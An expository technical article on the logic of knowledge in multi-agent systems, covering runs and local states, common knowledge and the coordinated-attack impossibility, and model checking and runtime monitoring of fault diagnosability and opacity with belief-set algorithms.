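# Model checking and runtime monitoring of knowledge in multi-agent systems

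## What it means for an agent in a system to know something

A multi-agent system is a collection of interacting agents, each with only partial information about the system. The agents may be processes in a computer network, robots, people, or programs built on language models. Some requirements on such systems concern what agents know. For example, an operator must learn of a fault, an outsider must never learn a secret, and no process may act before it knows that the others are ready. Such a requirement, written in a formal logic, is called an epistemic specification. Engineers can check it in two ways. In model checking, an algorithm uses a mathematical model of the system to decide, before the system goes into use, whether every possible execution meets the specification. In runtime monitoring, a program reads observations of a single execution as it happens and reports whether the specification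 holds.

Both methods need an exact meaning for "know" when the knower is a machine. Philosophers had studied the logic of knowledge since the 1950s, mostly for a single knower. Designers of network protocols talked about knowledge all the time without defining it. They would say, for example, that once the sender gets the acknowledgement, it knows that the packet has arrived and can discard its copy, but they left the word "know" out of their proofs. Halpern and Moses (1990) defined it in *Knowledge and Common Knowledge in a Distributed Environment*, a first version of which had appeared in 1984. Lomuscio and Penczek (2007), in *Symbolic Model Checking for Temporal-Epistemic Logics*, credit Parikh and Ramanujam, and also Rosenschein, with reaching the same kind of model independently. Fagin, Halpern and colleagues (1995) gave the definition its textbook form in *Reasoning About Knowledge*,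 and researchers still use it almost unchanged.

### Runs, local states and the definition of knowledge

An account of knowledge starts with an agent's local state, which is all the information available to the agent at a given moment. For a poker player, this includes the cards in hand, the bets so far and perhaps some gossip about who tends to bluff. Fagin and colleagues leave it to the modeller to decide whether to include less direct influences, such as an unhappy childhood. A global state combines the local states of all the agents with the state of the environment, which covers everything else that matters, such as messages in transit.

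A run r is one complete execution, which assigns a global state r(m) to every time m = 0, 1, 2, .... A point (r, m) is a moment in a particular run, and r_a(m) is the local state of agent a at that point. The system is the set R of all its possible runs. An interpreted system I = (R, π) combines R with a function π that fixes which basic facts are true in which global state.

Two points are indistinguishable to an agent if the agent has the same local state in both. Agent a knows φ at a point if φ is true at every point of the system that a cannot distinguish from that one. In symbols, with ⊨ meaning that the formula on the right is true at the point on the left:

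(I, r, m) ⊨ K_a φ if and only if (I, r′, m′) ⊨ φ for every point (r′, m′) of I with r′_a(m′) = r_a(m).

It follows that agents know only true things, that they know all the logical consequences of what they know, and that they know both what they know and what they do not know. Logicians call the logic with these properties S5. Philosophers have objected most to the claim that an agent always knows what it does not know, and a logic of belief has to drop the requirement that whatever an agent believes is true. Fagin and colleagues reply that the right notion of knowledge depends on the application.

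The definition also leaves out computation. An outside observer ascribes the knowledge, and the agent need not be able to use or report it. An agent whose local state contains the product of two large primes "knows" the primes, because every point with that local state involves the same two, even if factoring the product would take a century. A proof that an outsider does not know a secret is therefore a strong result, because no amount of computation on the outsider's information would determine the secret. But a proof that an operator knows of a fault does not show that the operator can recognize it in time, since the evidence may be in a log that nobody could interpret quickly enough.

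### One bit over a channel that loses messages

The standard example in the 1995 textbook is small enough to work through by hand. A sender S must get one bit to a receiver R over a channel that may lose any message in either direction. Messages that get through arrive in the same round they are sent. S sends the bit in every round until it receives an acknowledgement. R sends nothing until it receives the bit, then sends an acknowledgement in every round from the next one on.

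The local state of S consists of its bit and whether it has received an acknowledgement. The local state of R consists of the bit, if it has arrived. Six situations can then arise.

| Situation | State of S | State of R | K_R(bit = 0) | K_S K_R(bit = 0) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | nothing | false | false |
| 2 | 1 | nothing | false | false |
| 3 | 0 | 0 | true | false |
| 4 | 1 | 1 | false | false |
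| 5 | 0, acknowledged | 0 | true | true |
| 6 | 1, acknowledged | 1 | false | false |

R cannot distinguish 1 from 2, 3 from 5, or 4 from 6. S cannot distinguish 1 from 3 or 2 from 4, but it always recognises 5 and 6.

The formula K_R(bit = 0) is false in situation 1 because, although the bit is 0, R cannot rule out situation 2, where it is 1. The formula is true in situation 3 because the only other situation R considers possible is situation 5, where the bit is also 0. K_S K_R(bit = 0) is still false in situation 3. R knows the bit there, but S cannot rule out situation 1, where R does not. This formula becomes true only in situation 5, after S has received the acknowledgement. K_R K_S K_R(bit = 0) is false everywhere because R cannot distinguish situation 5 from situation 3, so R never has grounds to stop acknowledging. If S acknowledged R's acknowledgement, R could stop, but then S would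 never know when to stop sending its own acknowledgements.

### What a group knows

A group can know a fact in several senses, some stronger than others. To cross a junction safely, a driver must know that red means stop and also that the other drivers know it. Halpern and Moses define three notions of knowledge for a group G, which are used throughout the field.

Everyone in G knows φ, written E_G φ, if K_a φ is true for each member a of G. The group has distributed knowledge of φ, written D_G φ, if φ is true at every point where each member has the same local state as at the actual point. Roughly, this is what the members would know if they pooled their information. In situation 3, neither agent knows that the bit has arrived but the acknowledgement has not, because S cannot rule out situation 1 and R cannot rule out situation 5. Together they can rule out both, so they have distributed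 knowledge of it.

Common knowledge, C_G φ, is the strongest form of group knowledge. It means that everyone in the group knows φ, everyone knows that everyone knows φ, and so on without end. An equivalent test is easy to carry out. Two points are linked if some member of the group cannot distinguish them, and C_G φ is true at a point exactly when φ is true at every point reachable from it by a finite chain of links. In the bit protocol, R links 5 to 3, S links 3 to 1, and R links 1 to 2. This chain connects a point where the sender already holds an acknowledgement for a 0 to one where the bit is 1, so the value of the bit never becomes common knowledge.

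### Adding time

Temporal operators let a specification describe how knowledge changes. G φ means that φ is true now and at all later times, F φ that it is true now or at some later time, X φ that it is true at the next step, and P φ that it is true now or was true at some earlier time. We write (I, r, m) ⊨ F φ if (I, r, m′) ⊨ φ for some m′ ≥ m. The definition of G requires this for all m′ ≥ m, that of X for m′ = m + 1, and that of P for some m′ ≤ m. These operators refer only to times in the current run, whereas K_a also ranges over other runs. Many tools use a branching-time version of the logic, such as the one in Lomuscio and Penczek, where AG φ means that φ stays true on every continuation from the present state and EF φ means that some continuation reaches φ.

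Two specifications for the bit protocol, with "ack" for "S has received an acknowledgement", show the style:

- F(K_R(bit = 0) ∨ K_R(bit = 1)): the receiver eventually learns the bit.
- G(ack → (K_S K_R(bit = 0) ∨ K_S K_R(bit = 1))): whenever the sender has an acknowledgement, it knows that the receiver knows the bit.

### How much an agent remembers

The modeller must also decide how much of the past a local state keeps. In *Symbolic Model Checking Algorithms for Temporal-Epistemic Logic*, Huang and van der Meyden define local states in several ways from one finite model in which each agent makes an observation at every step. Under observational semantics, the local state is only the current observation. Under clock semantics, it is the current time and the current observation. Under perfect recall, it is the whole sequence of observations so far, one per clock tick. They also define an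 asynchronous variant of perfect recall for agents that have no clock and notice that time has passed only when their observation changes, so consecutive identical observations are recorded once.

The choice can affect whether an agent knows something. For example, K_R ¬ack means that the receiver, R, knows that the sender has no acknowledgement yet. R sends its first acknowledgement in the round after the bit arrives, so ¬ack is true when the bit arrives, but R does not necessarily know this. Suppose the bit is 0, and compare a run in which it arrives in round 1 with one in which it arrives in round 2.

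| Memory of R | State of R on arrival in round 2 | K_R ¬ack on arrival in round 1 | K_R ¬ack on arrival in round 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Observational | 0 | false | false |
| Clock | time 2, 0 | true | false |
| Perfect recall | nothing, nothing, 0 | true | true |
| Asynchronous perfect recall | nothing, 0 | false | false |

If R has only its current observation, it can tell that it holds a 0 but not how long it has held it. A clock helps at time 1, when no acknowledgement can have travelled yet. At time 2 the clock is not enough, because R could have received the bit in round 1 and sent the acknowledgement back in round 2. If R has perfect recall, it remembers that it had nothing at time 1, which rules out that history.

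Giving an agent more memory never removes its knowledge of basic facts. If an operator learns of a fault under observational semantics, the operator also learns of it under perfect recall. More memory can, however, break secrecy, because an outsider who cannot work out a secret from the current observation may be able to do so from a full record. Perfect recall is therefore the cautious assumption about an adversary, but no algorithm can decide the full logic under it.

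### The coordinated attack

In the bit protocol, the receiver never learns that the sender knows that the receiver knows the bit (K_R K_S K_R). Halpern and Moses used Jim Gray's 1978 story of the coordinated attack to show that this obstacle is general. *An Epistemic Analysis of Random Coordinated Attack* (2026) describes coordinated attack as the first distributed problem proved unsolvable.

Two divisions of an army are camped on hills on either side of an enemy. They will win if they attack at the same time, but a division that attacks alone will lose. General A and General B can communicate only by a messenger, who needs an hour for the trip and may get lost or captured. Neither general will attack without being sure that the other will. On this particular night, the messenger completes every trip.

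A sends B the message "let's attack at dawn". When it arrives, B knows of the plan, but A does not know that B knows. When B's acknowledgement arrives, A knows that B knows, but B does not know that A knows this. Each delivery adds one level of "knows that the other knows", but the latest sender still does not know whether its message arrived.

The proof that no number of messages is enough is by induction on the number delivered before the attack. With zero deliveries, B has never heard of the plan, so there is no joint attack. Assume that k deliveries are not enough, and suppose that k + 1 were. The sender of the last message attacks without knowing whether it arrived. Since the generals attack only together, the intended receiver must attack too, even if the message is lost. So k deliveries would have been enough, which contradicts the assumption.

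Halpern and Moses recast this argument in terms of knowledge. Let ψ be "both generals are attacking", and suppose ψ is true. A's actions depend only on A's own history, so A also attacks at every point it cannot distinguish from the actual one. Because the protocol is correct, B attacks at those points too. Hence A knows ψ, and by the same reasoning so does B. Since everyone knows ψ whenever it is true, everyone also knows that everyone knows it, and so on at every level, which makes ψ common knowledge. A correct protocol therefore lets the generals attack only when the attack is common knowledge.

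Messages that may get lost cannot produce common knowledge. Halpern and Moses take any run and remove its message deliveries one at a time, starting with the latest. At each step, some general cannot tell the shortened run from the longer one, so a fact is common knowledge in both runs or in neither. A fact is therefore common knowledge at a given time only if it would also have been common knowledge at that time had no messages been delivered. Since nobody attacks when no messages are delivered, the only correct protocols are those in which neither general ever attacks.

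Some common knowledge is still possible under the theorem. If the generals share a clock, at five o'clock it is common knowledge that it is five o'clock. With enough successful messenger trips, they can also reach any finite level of "everyone knows". In systems that work in synchronised rounds with a limit on the number of faulty agents, agents can use common knowledge as a condition for action. *Model Checking and Synthesis for Optimal Use of Knowledge in Consensus Protocols* (Alpturer, Huang and van der Meyden, 2025) studies protocols in which the non-faulty agents settle on a value at the same moment, once they have common knowledge that some agent started out preferring it. Over an unreliable channel, though, no protocol can meet a specification that requires new common knowledge, so the engineer has to require less. Halpern and Moses propose weaker versions of common knowledge for this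 purpose, which correspond to acting together eventually or within a fixed time of each other.

### Checking a model instead of proving a theorem

Early attempts to verify such specifications automatically relied on proof. An engineer described the system with a set of axioms, and a theorem prover tried to derive the specification from them. *An Operational Semantics for Knowledge Bases* (Fagin, Halpern and colleagues, 1994) describes a similar approach in AI research on knowledge representation, where an agent counted as knowing a fact if the fact was provable from the formulas in its knowledge base. *Model Checking vs. Theorem Proving: A Manifesto* (Halpern and Vardi, 1991) argued instead for building a model of the situation and evaluating the formula in it.

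A major reason to use model checking instead of testing provability is that it takes less computation. A formula is provable if it is true in every structure that satisfies the axioms. The simplest decision procedure in the 1995 textbook searches all structures with up to 2ⁿ states, where n is the length of the formula. For a formula of twenty symbols, the structures can have about a million states each, and the number of structures to try is vastly larger. Model checking examines only one structure. The algorithm lists the parts of the formula from shortest to longest and labels every state with the parts that are true there. A state gets the label K_a φ if every state that a cannot distinguish from it already has the label φ. The running time is proportional to the size of the model times the length of the formula. The table of six situations above shows this algorithm carried out by hand.

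A model also makes ignorance easy to express. It can leave S uncertain whether its message arrived by including runs where the message arrives and runs where it does not. Axioms would have to state explicitly what each agent does not know, and what the others do not know about that agent's ignorance.

A model check covers only one model, while a proof covers every system that satisfies the axioms. There is no general procedure for checking infinite models, and even finite ones can become too large to check, because the number of states grows exponentially with the number of variables in the system's description. Someone also has to choose the states and runs, which Fagin and colleagues call "far more of an art than a science". Still, practice moved toward model checking, as Halpern and Vardi wanted. According to Lomuscio and Penczek, theorem proving for epistemic logic never became popular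 as a way to verify concrete systems, and model checking for it began at the very end of the 1990s.

### All runs or this run

A model checker evaluates a specification over all runs of a model, while a monitor evaluates it only on the run it is observing, so their verdicts can differ and both be correct. For example, a model checker rejects the specification that the receiver eventually learns the bit, because the model contains a run in which the channel loses every message. But when the system operates, the channel might lose three messages and then deliver the bit in round 4. A monitor can only report "undecided" after the three losses, but it reports "true" in round 4, and nothing later in the run can change that verdict.

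Knowledge requirements are harder to monitor than ordinary temporal ones. The truth of a formula with only temporal operators depends on the run alone, but a formula containing K_a also depends on possible runs that did not happen. Suppose that S has a clock and the bit arrives in round 1. If the channel never loses messages, S knows at time 1 that R has the bit, because the bit has arrived by then in every run. If the channel can lose messages, S does not know this, even though a log of round 1 would be identical in both cases.

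A monitor of knowledge therefore needs a model of what else could have happened, and mistakes in that model can make its results wrong, just as they can for a model checker. If the real channel can flip a bit as well as lose it, a receiver that holds a 0 does not know that the sender's bit is 0. Both methods would report that it does if they used the model with six situations, which leaves out flipped bits.

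## Detecting faults and keeping secrets, from 1995

Two of the simplest epistemic specifications concern a single hidden event. One requires an observer to find out that a fault has occurred, and the other that an observer never find out that a secret event has occurred. Control engineers first studied both without a logic of knowledge. In the early 1990s a researcher from Johnson Controls, a maker of building controls, worked with a group at the University of Michigan on finding faults in heating systems. If no sensor reports that a valve is stuck, for example, the operator has to infer it from other readings. The group's paper, *Diagnosability of discrete-event systems* (Sampath, Sengupta and colleagues, 1995), defined when such an inference is always possible. Work on secrets followed about ten years later, under the name opacity.

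In the lecture notes *Runtime Verification*, Bollig (2026) writes both requirements as formulas about knowledge. At every step of a run, some basic facts are true, and the observer *a* sees only certain kinds of fact. The observer has perfect recall and makes one observation per step.

### Learning that a fault has occurred

Let e be true at the step where a fault occurs, and suppose that a cannot see e. Eventual detection is the requirement

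G(e → F K_a P e).

Whenever a fault occurs, a knows at that step or later that a fault has occurred. The operator P matters because the fault may last only one step, while the evidence for it arrives afterwards. Bounded detection replaces F with X^D, which means "D steps later":

G(e → X^D K_a P e).

An observer with perfect recall never loses the knowledge that a fault has occurred, so knowing it after exactly D steps is the same as knowing it within D steps. A system is diagnosable, in the sense of Sampath and colleagues, if the bounded formula is true for some D.

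Bollig compares four small systems, S1 to S4. The observer sees two signals, p and r. Each system has a fault-free run that shows p at every step forever, and the systems differ only in their faulty runs.

| System | Faulty runs | What the observer sees in them | Detection |
|---|---|---|---|
| S1 | p for a while, then p with e, then p once, then r forever | p for a while, then r forever | within 2 steps |
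| S2 | p for a while, then p with e, then p forever | p forever | never |
| S3 | p for a while, then e alone, then p forever | p, one blank step, then p forever | at once |
| S4 | p for a while, then p with e, then p for any finite time, then r forever | p for a while, then r forever | eventually, with no fixed limit |

In S1, the signal r always appears two steps after a fault and never appears without one. In S2, a faulty run looks exactly like the fault-free one, so an observer can't detect the fault, however long it waits.

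Detection in S3 depends on what the observer can notice and remember. The fault shows up as a step with no signal, which never happens in the fault-free run. An observer that kept only its current observation would know of the fault during that step but not at the next one. In the older event-based models, an invisible event leaves no gap in the record, so an observer would see only a series of p's and S3 would not be diagnosable.

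S4 satisfies the eventual formula, because r eventually appears in every faulty run and never in the fault-free one. But it does not satisfy the bounded formula for any D. For every D, S4 has a run in which the fault occurs at the first step and p continues for more than D steps afterwards. At the deadline, the observer has seen only p's and cannot rule out the fault-free run.

### When eventual detection gives a deadline

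This gap cannot arise in a finite model where every infinite path counts as a run. Suppose such a model has n states and no deadline works. Then for every D, there is a faulty run and a fault-free run that look the same until D steps after the fault. At each step the two runs are in some pair of states, and there are only n² pairs, so if D is at least n², some pair must occur twice after the fault. Repeating the stretch between the two occurrences forever produces a faulty run and a fault-free run that always look the same, so the observer never learns of that fault. Eventual detection therefore fails whenever bounded detection fails for every D.

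This argument does not apply to S4 because not every path through its model counts as a run. The model has a loop that produces p after the fault, but no run may stay in the loop forever. Without this condition, S4 would contain the faulty runs of S2 and fail both formulas. Engineers often add such conditions, called fairness assumptions, to state that a message eventually arrives or that a process eventually gets its turn. These assumptions set no time limit, so detection that relies on them has no deadline.

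Even when a fault is certain to be detected by some deadline, that deadline can be too long to be useful. *A Note on Fault Diagnosis Algorithms* (Cassez, 2010) shows that, for observers that cannot count invisible steps, a system with n states is diagnosable exactly when it is diagnosable within 2n² steps. For a model with 1,000 states, this is two million steps, or about 23 days at one step per second. An operator who needs to know about a fault within a minute should include that limit in the specification.

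### Searching for two runs that look alike

An observer does not know of a fault if some fault-free run produces the same observations. Bounded detection therefore fails exactly when, for some step k, the system has two runs that look the same to the observer up to step k + D, one with a fault at step k and the other with no fault up to step k + D. An algorithm can search for such a pair directly.

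1. Make two copies of the model and remove the fault transitions from the second.
2. Let the copies move together, and allow a joint step only if both produce the same observation.
3. When a fault occurs in the first copy, start a counter that runs up to D.
4. Search for a reachable joint state in which the counter has reached D.

If the search finds such a state, the path to it is a pair of runs that shows why detection fails, and often where another sensor would help. If no such state exists, the system is diagnosable within D steps. On S2, the search finds such a state for every D by pairing any faulty run with the fault-free run.

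These paired copies are called a twin plant. The survey *Estimation and Verification of Partially-Observed Discrete-Event Systems* (2019) notes that the twin plant's size grows with the square of the model's size. The check therefore takes polynomial time. With 1,000 states and a deadline of 10 steps, a computer has to visit at most 12 million joint states, which is easy. An engineer who only wants to know whether some deadline exists doesn't need the counter. Cassez instead searches for a loop that the faulty copy can follow forever while the fault-free copy still matches it, and standard model checkers can do this search.

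Earlier versions of the test assumed that the system never halts and never enters an endless cycle of invisible events. Cassez allows invisible cycles and handles halting by adding an invisible loop to any state where the model stops, and states that this does not affect whether the system is diagnosable. Zhang (2026), in *A remark on diagnosability verification*, gives a small counterexample to the same claim in a 2011 paper by other researchers. A system that halts immediately after a fault can count as diagnosable trivially, because the run never reaches the deadline. With the loop added, the run continues without visible events and detection fails. I would not call either result a mathematical error, because they answer different questions. An operator who cannot distinguish a halted machine from a slow one needs the version with the loop.

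### From the check to a working detector

The formula for bounded detection describes what an observer could infer in principle, and it also determines whether a device can be built to make that inference. A diagnoser with delay D is a function that takes the observations so far and outputs 1 for an alarm and 0 otherwise. It must never output 1 while the run is fault-free, and it must output 1 from D steps after a fault onward. Bollig, Függer and colleagues (2026) give a short proof in *Agent-Alternation-Free Epistemic Metric Temporal Logic with Past* that such a function exists exactly when the system satisfies G(e → X^D K_a P e).

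Suppose first that the system satisfies the formula. The diagnoser can then output 1 exactly when K_a P e is true, because what a knows depends only on what a has observed. It never raises a false alarm, since agents know only true things. The formula guarantees that the alarm is on D steps after a fault, and perfect recall keeps it on.

Now suppose that a diagnoser exists but the formula is false. Then in some run a fault occurs and, D steps later, the observer still does not know of it. So some fault-free run has the same observations. The diagnoser receives the same input in both runs and must give the same output. But it has to output 1 in the faulty run and 0 in the fault-free one, which is impossible.

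When a check fails, the second half of the proof shows that no program can use those observations to meet the deadline without false alarms. The engineer has to add a sensor, extend the deadline or tolerate some errors. When the check succeeds, the first half shows how to build a program that works. The program tracks the belief set, which is the set of model states that the observations so far do not rule out, and raises the alarm when every possibility includes a past fault. Writing that program out in advance as a finite machine can take exponentially many states, although checking that it exists takes only polynomial time.

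An output of 0 means only that the observer does not yet know of a fault. An operator may also want the observer to know, whenever the run has been fault-free so far, that it was fault-free up to D steps ago. For a single observer, Bollig proves that this requirement is equivalent to detecting faults within D steps. Both fail exactly when a fault-free run looks the same as a run whose fault is at least D steps old. So when a diagnoser's output has stayed at 0, the observer knows that there was no fault up to D steps ago.

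### More than one observer

The equivalence breaks down when several observers watch different parts of a system and cannot communicate. In decentralized diagnosis, or codiagnosis, at least one of them must learn of each fault:

G(e → X^D (K_1 P e ∨ K_2 P e)).

Confirmation likewise requires at least one observer to know that the system was fault-free up to D steps ago. Bollig gives examples where two observers can do one of these but not the other. The observers are like two operators in separate control rooms, each with a lamp the other cannot see.

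In one system, both lamps stay dark until a fault occurs. One step after the fault, exactly one lamp flashes, and then both stay dark forever. The operator whose lamp flashes knows that there has been a fault, so detection takes one step. But if there has been no fault, neither operator can confirm this, because each sees a dark lamp, just as they would if a fault had made the other operator's lamp flash.

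In another system, everything happens at the first step. Either the first lamp flashes, the second lamp flashes, or a fault occurs and both stay dark. An operator who sees a flash knows immediately that there is no fault. If there is a fault, each operator sees a dark lamp and thinks the other's may have flashed, so neither can ever detect the fault.

A telephone line between the two operators would solve both problems. If they learned that neither lamp had flashed, they could conclude that no fault had occurred before the current step in the first system, and that one had occurred in the second. The operators have distributed knowledge of these facts, but codiagnosis requires at least one operator to know them individually.

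Having several observers also makes the check harder. To show that nobody knows of a fault, the algorithm has to find a fault-free run for each observer that matches what that observer saw, and these runs can all be different. The search therefore needs one copy of the model for the faulty run and another for each observer, so the number of joint states grows exponentially with the number of observers. Cassez (2010), in *The Complexity of Codiagnosability for Discrete Event and Timed Systems*, proved that the problem is PSPACE-complete, which means that it can be solved with a polynomial amount of memory and is as hard as any problem that can. The known algorithms for such problems take exponential time in the worst case.

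Codiagnosability can be checked in polynomial time if the number of observers is fixed at two or three, but not if the number is part of the input, unless a widely held conjecture fails. The literature has been careless about this distinction. Zhang corrects the 2011 paper for claiming a polynomial-time algorithm, and Bollig's notes also describe codiagnosability as polynomial.

### Keeping an event secret

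For opacity, let s be true at the step where a secret event occurs, and suppose that the observer a, now an adversary, cannot see s. The system is opaque if

G ¬K_a P s.

Agent a never knows in any run that the secret event has occurred. Whenever the event has occurred, some run without it must look the same to a.

If the hidden event in S2 is a secret instead of a fault, S2 is opaque for the same reason that it is not diagnosable. S1, S3 and S4 all reveal the event. A system can be neither diagnosable nor opaque, because diagnosability requires every occurrence of the event to be revealed and opacity requires that none is. An example is a system that has all the runs of S1 and S2, where some hidden events lead to r and others leave no trace.

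The formula only prevents an adversary from knowing that the event has occurred. Opacity still allows an adversary who sees that an employee was logged out all day to know that the employee did not open a confidential file. For something like a medical diagnosis, a negative answer can be as sensitive as a positive one, so Bollig also defines a two-sided version, G ¬(K_a P s ∨ K_a ¬P s), in which the adversary can never know whether the event has occurred.

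Checking opacity is PSPACE-complete, even with one observer, because comparing runs in pairs is not enough to establish a violation. A pair of runs that look alike is enough to violate diagnosability, but opacity fails only when the secret occurs in a run and in every run that looks like it. The algorithm therefore has to follow the whole belief set. A model with n states can have about 2ⁿ such sets. The algorithm can explore them one at a time, which keeps the memory polynomial but not the time.

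To prove that the problem really is this hard, Bollig reduces a known hard problem to it. A nondeterministic finite automaton reads a word letter by letter, may have several possible moves at each letter, and accepts the word if at least one sequence of moves ends in an accepting state. Deciding whether such an automaton accepts every word over its alphabet, the universality problem, is PSPACE-complete. Given an automaton N, build a system with two kinds of run:

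- In a private run, the secret occurs at the first step. The system then spells out any word at all, followed by an end marker forever.
- In a public run, nothing happens at the first step. The system then spells out a word that N accepts, followed by the same end marker forever.

The observer sees everything except the secret. If N rejects some word, only a private run can produce it, so an observer who sees that word and the end marker knows that the secret occurred. If N accepts every word, each private run looks the same as some public run, so the observer never knows that the secret occurred. The system is therefore opaque exactly when N accepts every word, and a fast algorithm for opacity would also give a fast algorithm for universality.

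### Secrecy for the last K steps

Some secrets matter only for a while. A convoy may need to hide where it is now and where it was an hour ago, but not where it was last month. K-step opacity keeps secrets from the last K steps hidden but allows an observer to learn older ones.

With K = 0, the observer must never know that the system is currently in a secret state, but may find out later that it was in one. *Verifying Weak and Strong k-Step Opacity in Discrete-Event Systems* (Balun and Masopust, 2022) gives an example. The observer sees an event a, after which the system may be in a secret state or an ordinary one. The event b can follow only from the secret state, so an observer who then sees b knows that the system was in the secret state one step ago. The system therefore fails one-step opacity.

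There are two versions of the requirement for larger K. Write Y^j s for "s was true j steps ago", and let s now mean that the system is in a secret state. If every step produces one observation, the versions are:

- Weak K-step opacity: G ¬K_a Y^j s, for each j from 0 to K.
- Strong K-step opacity: G ¬K_a (s ∨ Y s ∨ … ∨ Y^K s).

Under the weak version, the observer can never identify a moment in the last K steps when the system was in a secret state. Under the strong version, the observer can never know that there was such a moment. The two differ because an observer can know that the system was in a secret state at some point without knowing when.

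Balun and Masopust show that a system can satisfy weak opacity and still reveal that it has been in a secret state. In their example, the system enters its only secret state with a visible event and can then move to an ordinary state with an invisible one. After the visible event, the observer knows that the system has been in the secret state but cannot tell whether it is still there, which is enough for weak opacity. If the visit itself must stay secret, an engineer needs the strong version. With no limit on K, the strong version becomes G ¬K_a P s, the original definition of opacity.

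For a finite model, a long enough window gives the same guarantee as an unlimited one, just as a long enough deadline does for diagnosis, but the window may have to be far longer than the deadline. A system with n states that satisfies weak opacity for 2ⁿ − 2 steps satisfies it forever. With 20 states, this is 1,048,574 steps, compared with 800 for Cassez's bound on detection. The known bound for the strong version is also exponential, although *Verification of Strong K-Step Opacity for Discrete-Event Systems* (2022) lowers it.

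Shortening the window does little to speed up the check. Weak K-step opacity is still PSPACE-complete, and Balun and Masopust's algorithm takes time exponential in the number of states for every K. Older algorithms have a better worst case only for very short windows, which means fewer than six steps for a model with 1,000 states and ten kinds of visible event.

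## Checking agents that remember everything, from 1999

The checks for faults and secrets each handle one kind of formula, but other specifications combine knowledge and time more freely. For example, one might require that a supervisor always know whether an operator knows of a fault. In 1999, Ron van der Meyden and Nikolay Shilov published the first analysis of model checking for the logic of knowledge and linear time under perfect recall. They found an algorithm for formulas without common knowledge, but the computation it needs grows extremely fast as knowledge operators nest more deeply. They also proved that no algorithm can handle every formula with common knowledge.

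### Replacing histories with belief sets

Under perfect recall, an agent's knowledge depends on its whole record of observations, which grows at every step even though the model is finite. In system S2 from the previous section, a fault leaves no trace, so after m steps the observer has to consider m + 1 histories: one without a fault, and one for each step at which the fault may have occurred. An algorithm that listed the histories for every m would never finish.

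However, all these histories end in one of two states, one before the fault and one after it. The system's possible next steps depend only on its current state, so the algorithm can discard the histories and keep only the belief set. A model with n states has at most 2ⁿ belief sets, however long the system runs.

The algorithm can also update the belief set without looking back. If the current set is B and agent a now observes o, the new set is

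B′ = {q′ : some q in B has a transition to q′ that a observes as o}.

Bollig proves by induction on the number of observations that this rule always gives the right set. The algorithm must first delete any state from which no permitted run continues. Otherwise the belief set could include situations that never arise, and the agent would appear to know less than it does.

System S1 makes a small example. It has three states:

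- In state 0, there has been no fault. The next step shows p and leads back to 0, or to 1 if the fault occurs at that step.
- In state 1, the fault has just occurred. The next step shows p and leads to 2.
- In state 2, the fault is at least one step old. Every further step shows r and stays in 2.

As before, the observer a sees only p and r. The formula P e is true in states 1 and 2 and false in state 0. Suppose the fault occurs at step 3.

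| Step | Actual state | a observes | Belief set of a | K_a P e |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| start | 0 | nothing yet | {0} | false |
| 1 | 0 | p | {0, 1} | false |
| 2 | 0 | p | {0, 1, 2} | false |
| 3 | 1 | p | {0, 1, 2} | false |
| 4 | 2 | p | {0, 1, 2} | false |
| 5 | 2 | r | {2} | true |
| 6 | 2 | r | {2} | true |

State 2 enters the belief set at step 2 because the fault could have occurred at step 1. The set then stays the same until r appears. Only state 2 has a transition that shows r, so seeing r rules out the other two states, and agent a then knows that a fault has occurred.

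Three states have eight subsets, but only four ever appear as belief sets here. These four are the states of a small automaton that reads a's observations and accepts when P e is true in every state of the current set. Bollig calls such an automaton a knowledge monitor. A model checker uses it as a component, and it can also run alongside a live system.

Belief sets can also handle an agent whose access to the system changes during a run. *Changing Observations in Epistemic Temporal Logic* (Barrière, Maubert and colleagues, 2018) describes a system with two security clearances, neither of which ever reveals a certain secret on its own. In one run, a user with one clearance has the belief set {s4, s5} after two steps, and the secret is true in s5. The user then switches to the other clearance, which shows that the system is in s5 or s6. Only s5 is in both sets, so the user learns the secret,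 a leak that checking each clearance separately would miss.

### Labelling runs with the truth of a formula

In the three-state example, the current state determines whether a fault has occurred, but this is not true of every model. Bollig and colleagues give an example in which an invisible fact p is true at the first step of one run and false throughout another, and both runs reach the same state q after two steps. The set of possible system states is then {q}, which does not determine whether P p is true. The algorithm therefore has to add memory to the model before it computes belief sets.

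It does this by building an automaton that produces the same runs as the model and labels each position with the truth of a formula. Bollig's construction starts with the smallest parts of the formula and works outward:

- For a basic fact, the automaton stores one bit that records whether the fact is true at the current step.
- For ¬φ, it reverses the label of φ. For φ ∧ ψ, it runs the automata for φ and ψ side by side and combines their labels.
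- For P φ, the label is true if φ is true now or the label was already true at the previous step.
- For F φ, the label is true if φ is true now or the label will be true at the next step. Since the next step has not happened yet, the automaton branches on both labels and keeps only the continuations that agree with them. An extra condition excludes runs where the label promises φ forever and φ never comes.

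In the merging-runs example, the label splits q into two states, one where p has occurred and one where it has not. The belief set contains both, so K_a P p is correctly false. A belief set can also contain the same system state with both labels for a future event. In S1, the observer at step 1 considers it possible that the system is in state 0 and will fail later, and also that it is in state 0 and will never fail.

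To label K_a φ, the algorithm combines the knowledge monitor for φ with the original system. Each combined state is a pair (B, q), where B is a's belief set and q is the system's actual state. The label K_a φ is true at (B, q) if every member of B is labelled φ. The algorithm can then treat K_a φ like any other labelled formula and move outward to the next operator.

After labelling the whole formula, the algorithm searches for a permitted run with the label "false" at its first step. The specification fails exactly if such a run exists. To find one, the algorithm looks for a path in the automaton that begins with this label and leads to a loop that a permitted run can repeat forever. Any path it finds is a run that violates the specification. Computer scientists call this search an emptiness test because it determines whether the set of counterexamples is empty.

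For S1, the test confirms that the observer detects every fault within two steps, because two steps after a fault the combined automaton is always in the pair ({2}, 2), where K_a P e is true. With a deadline of one step, the test finds a counterexample. If the fault occurs at step 1, the pair at step 2 is ({0, 1, 2}, 2), where K_a P e is false.

### Why knowledge about knowledge costs so much

Suppose a supervisor b watches the same system but sees only that time passes. To determine what b knows about a's knowledge, the algorithm computes belief sets for b whose members are the pairs it built for a.

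| Step | Belief set of b |
|---|---|
| 1 | ({0, 1}, 0), ({0, 1}, 1) |
| 2 | ({0, 1, 2}, 0), ({0, 1, 2}, 1), ({0, 1, 2}, 2) |
| 3 and later | the pairs at step 2, and ({2}, 2) |

The formula K_a P e is true only in the pair ({2}, 2). At steps 1 and 2, b's belief set does not contain this pair, so b knows that a does not know of any fault. From step 3 on, the set contains pairs with both labels, so b no longer knows whether a knows of one.

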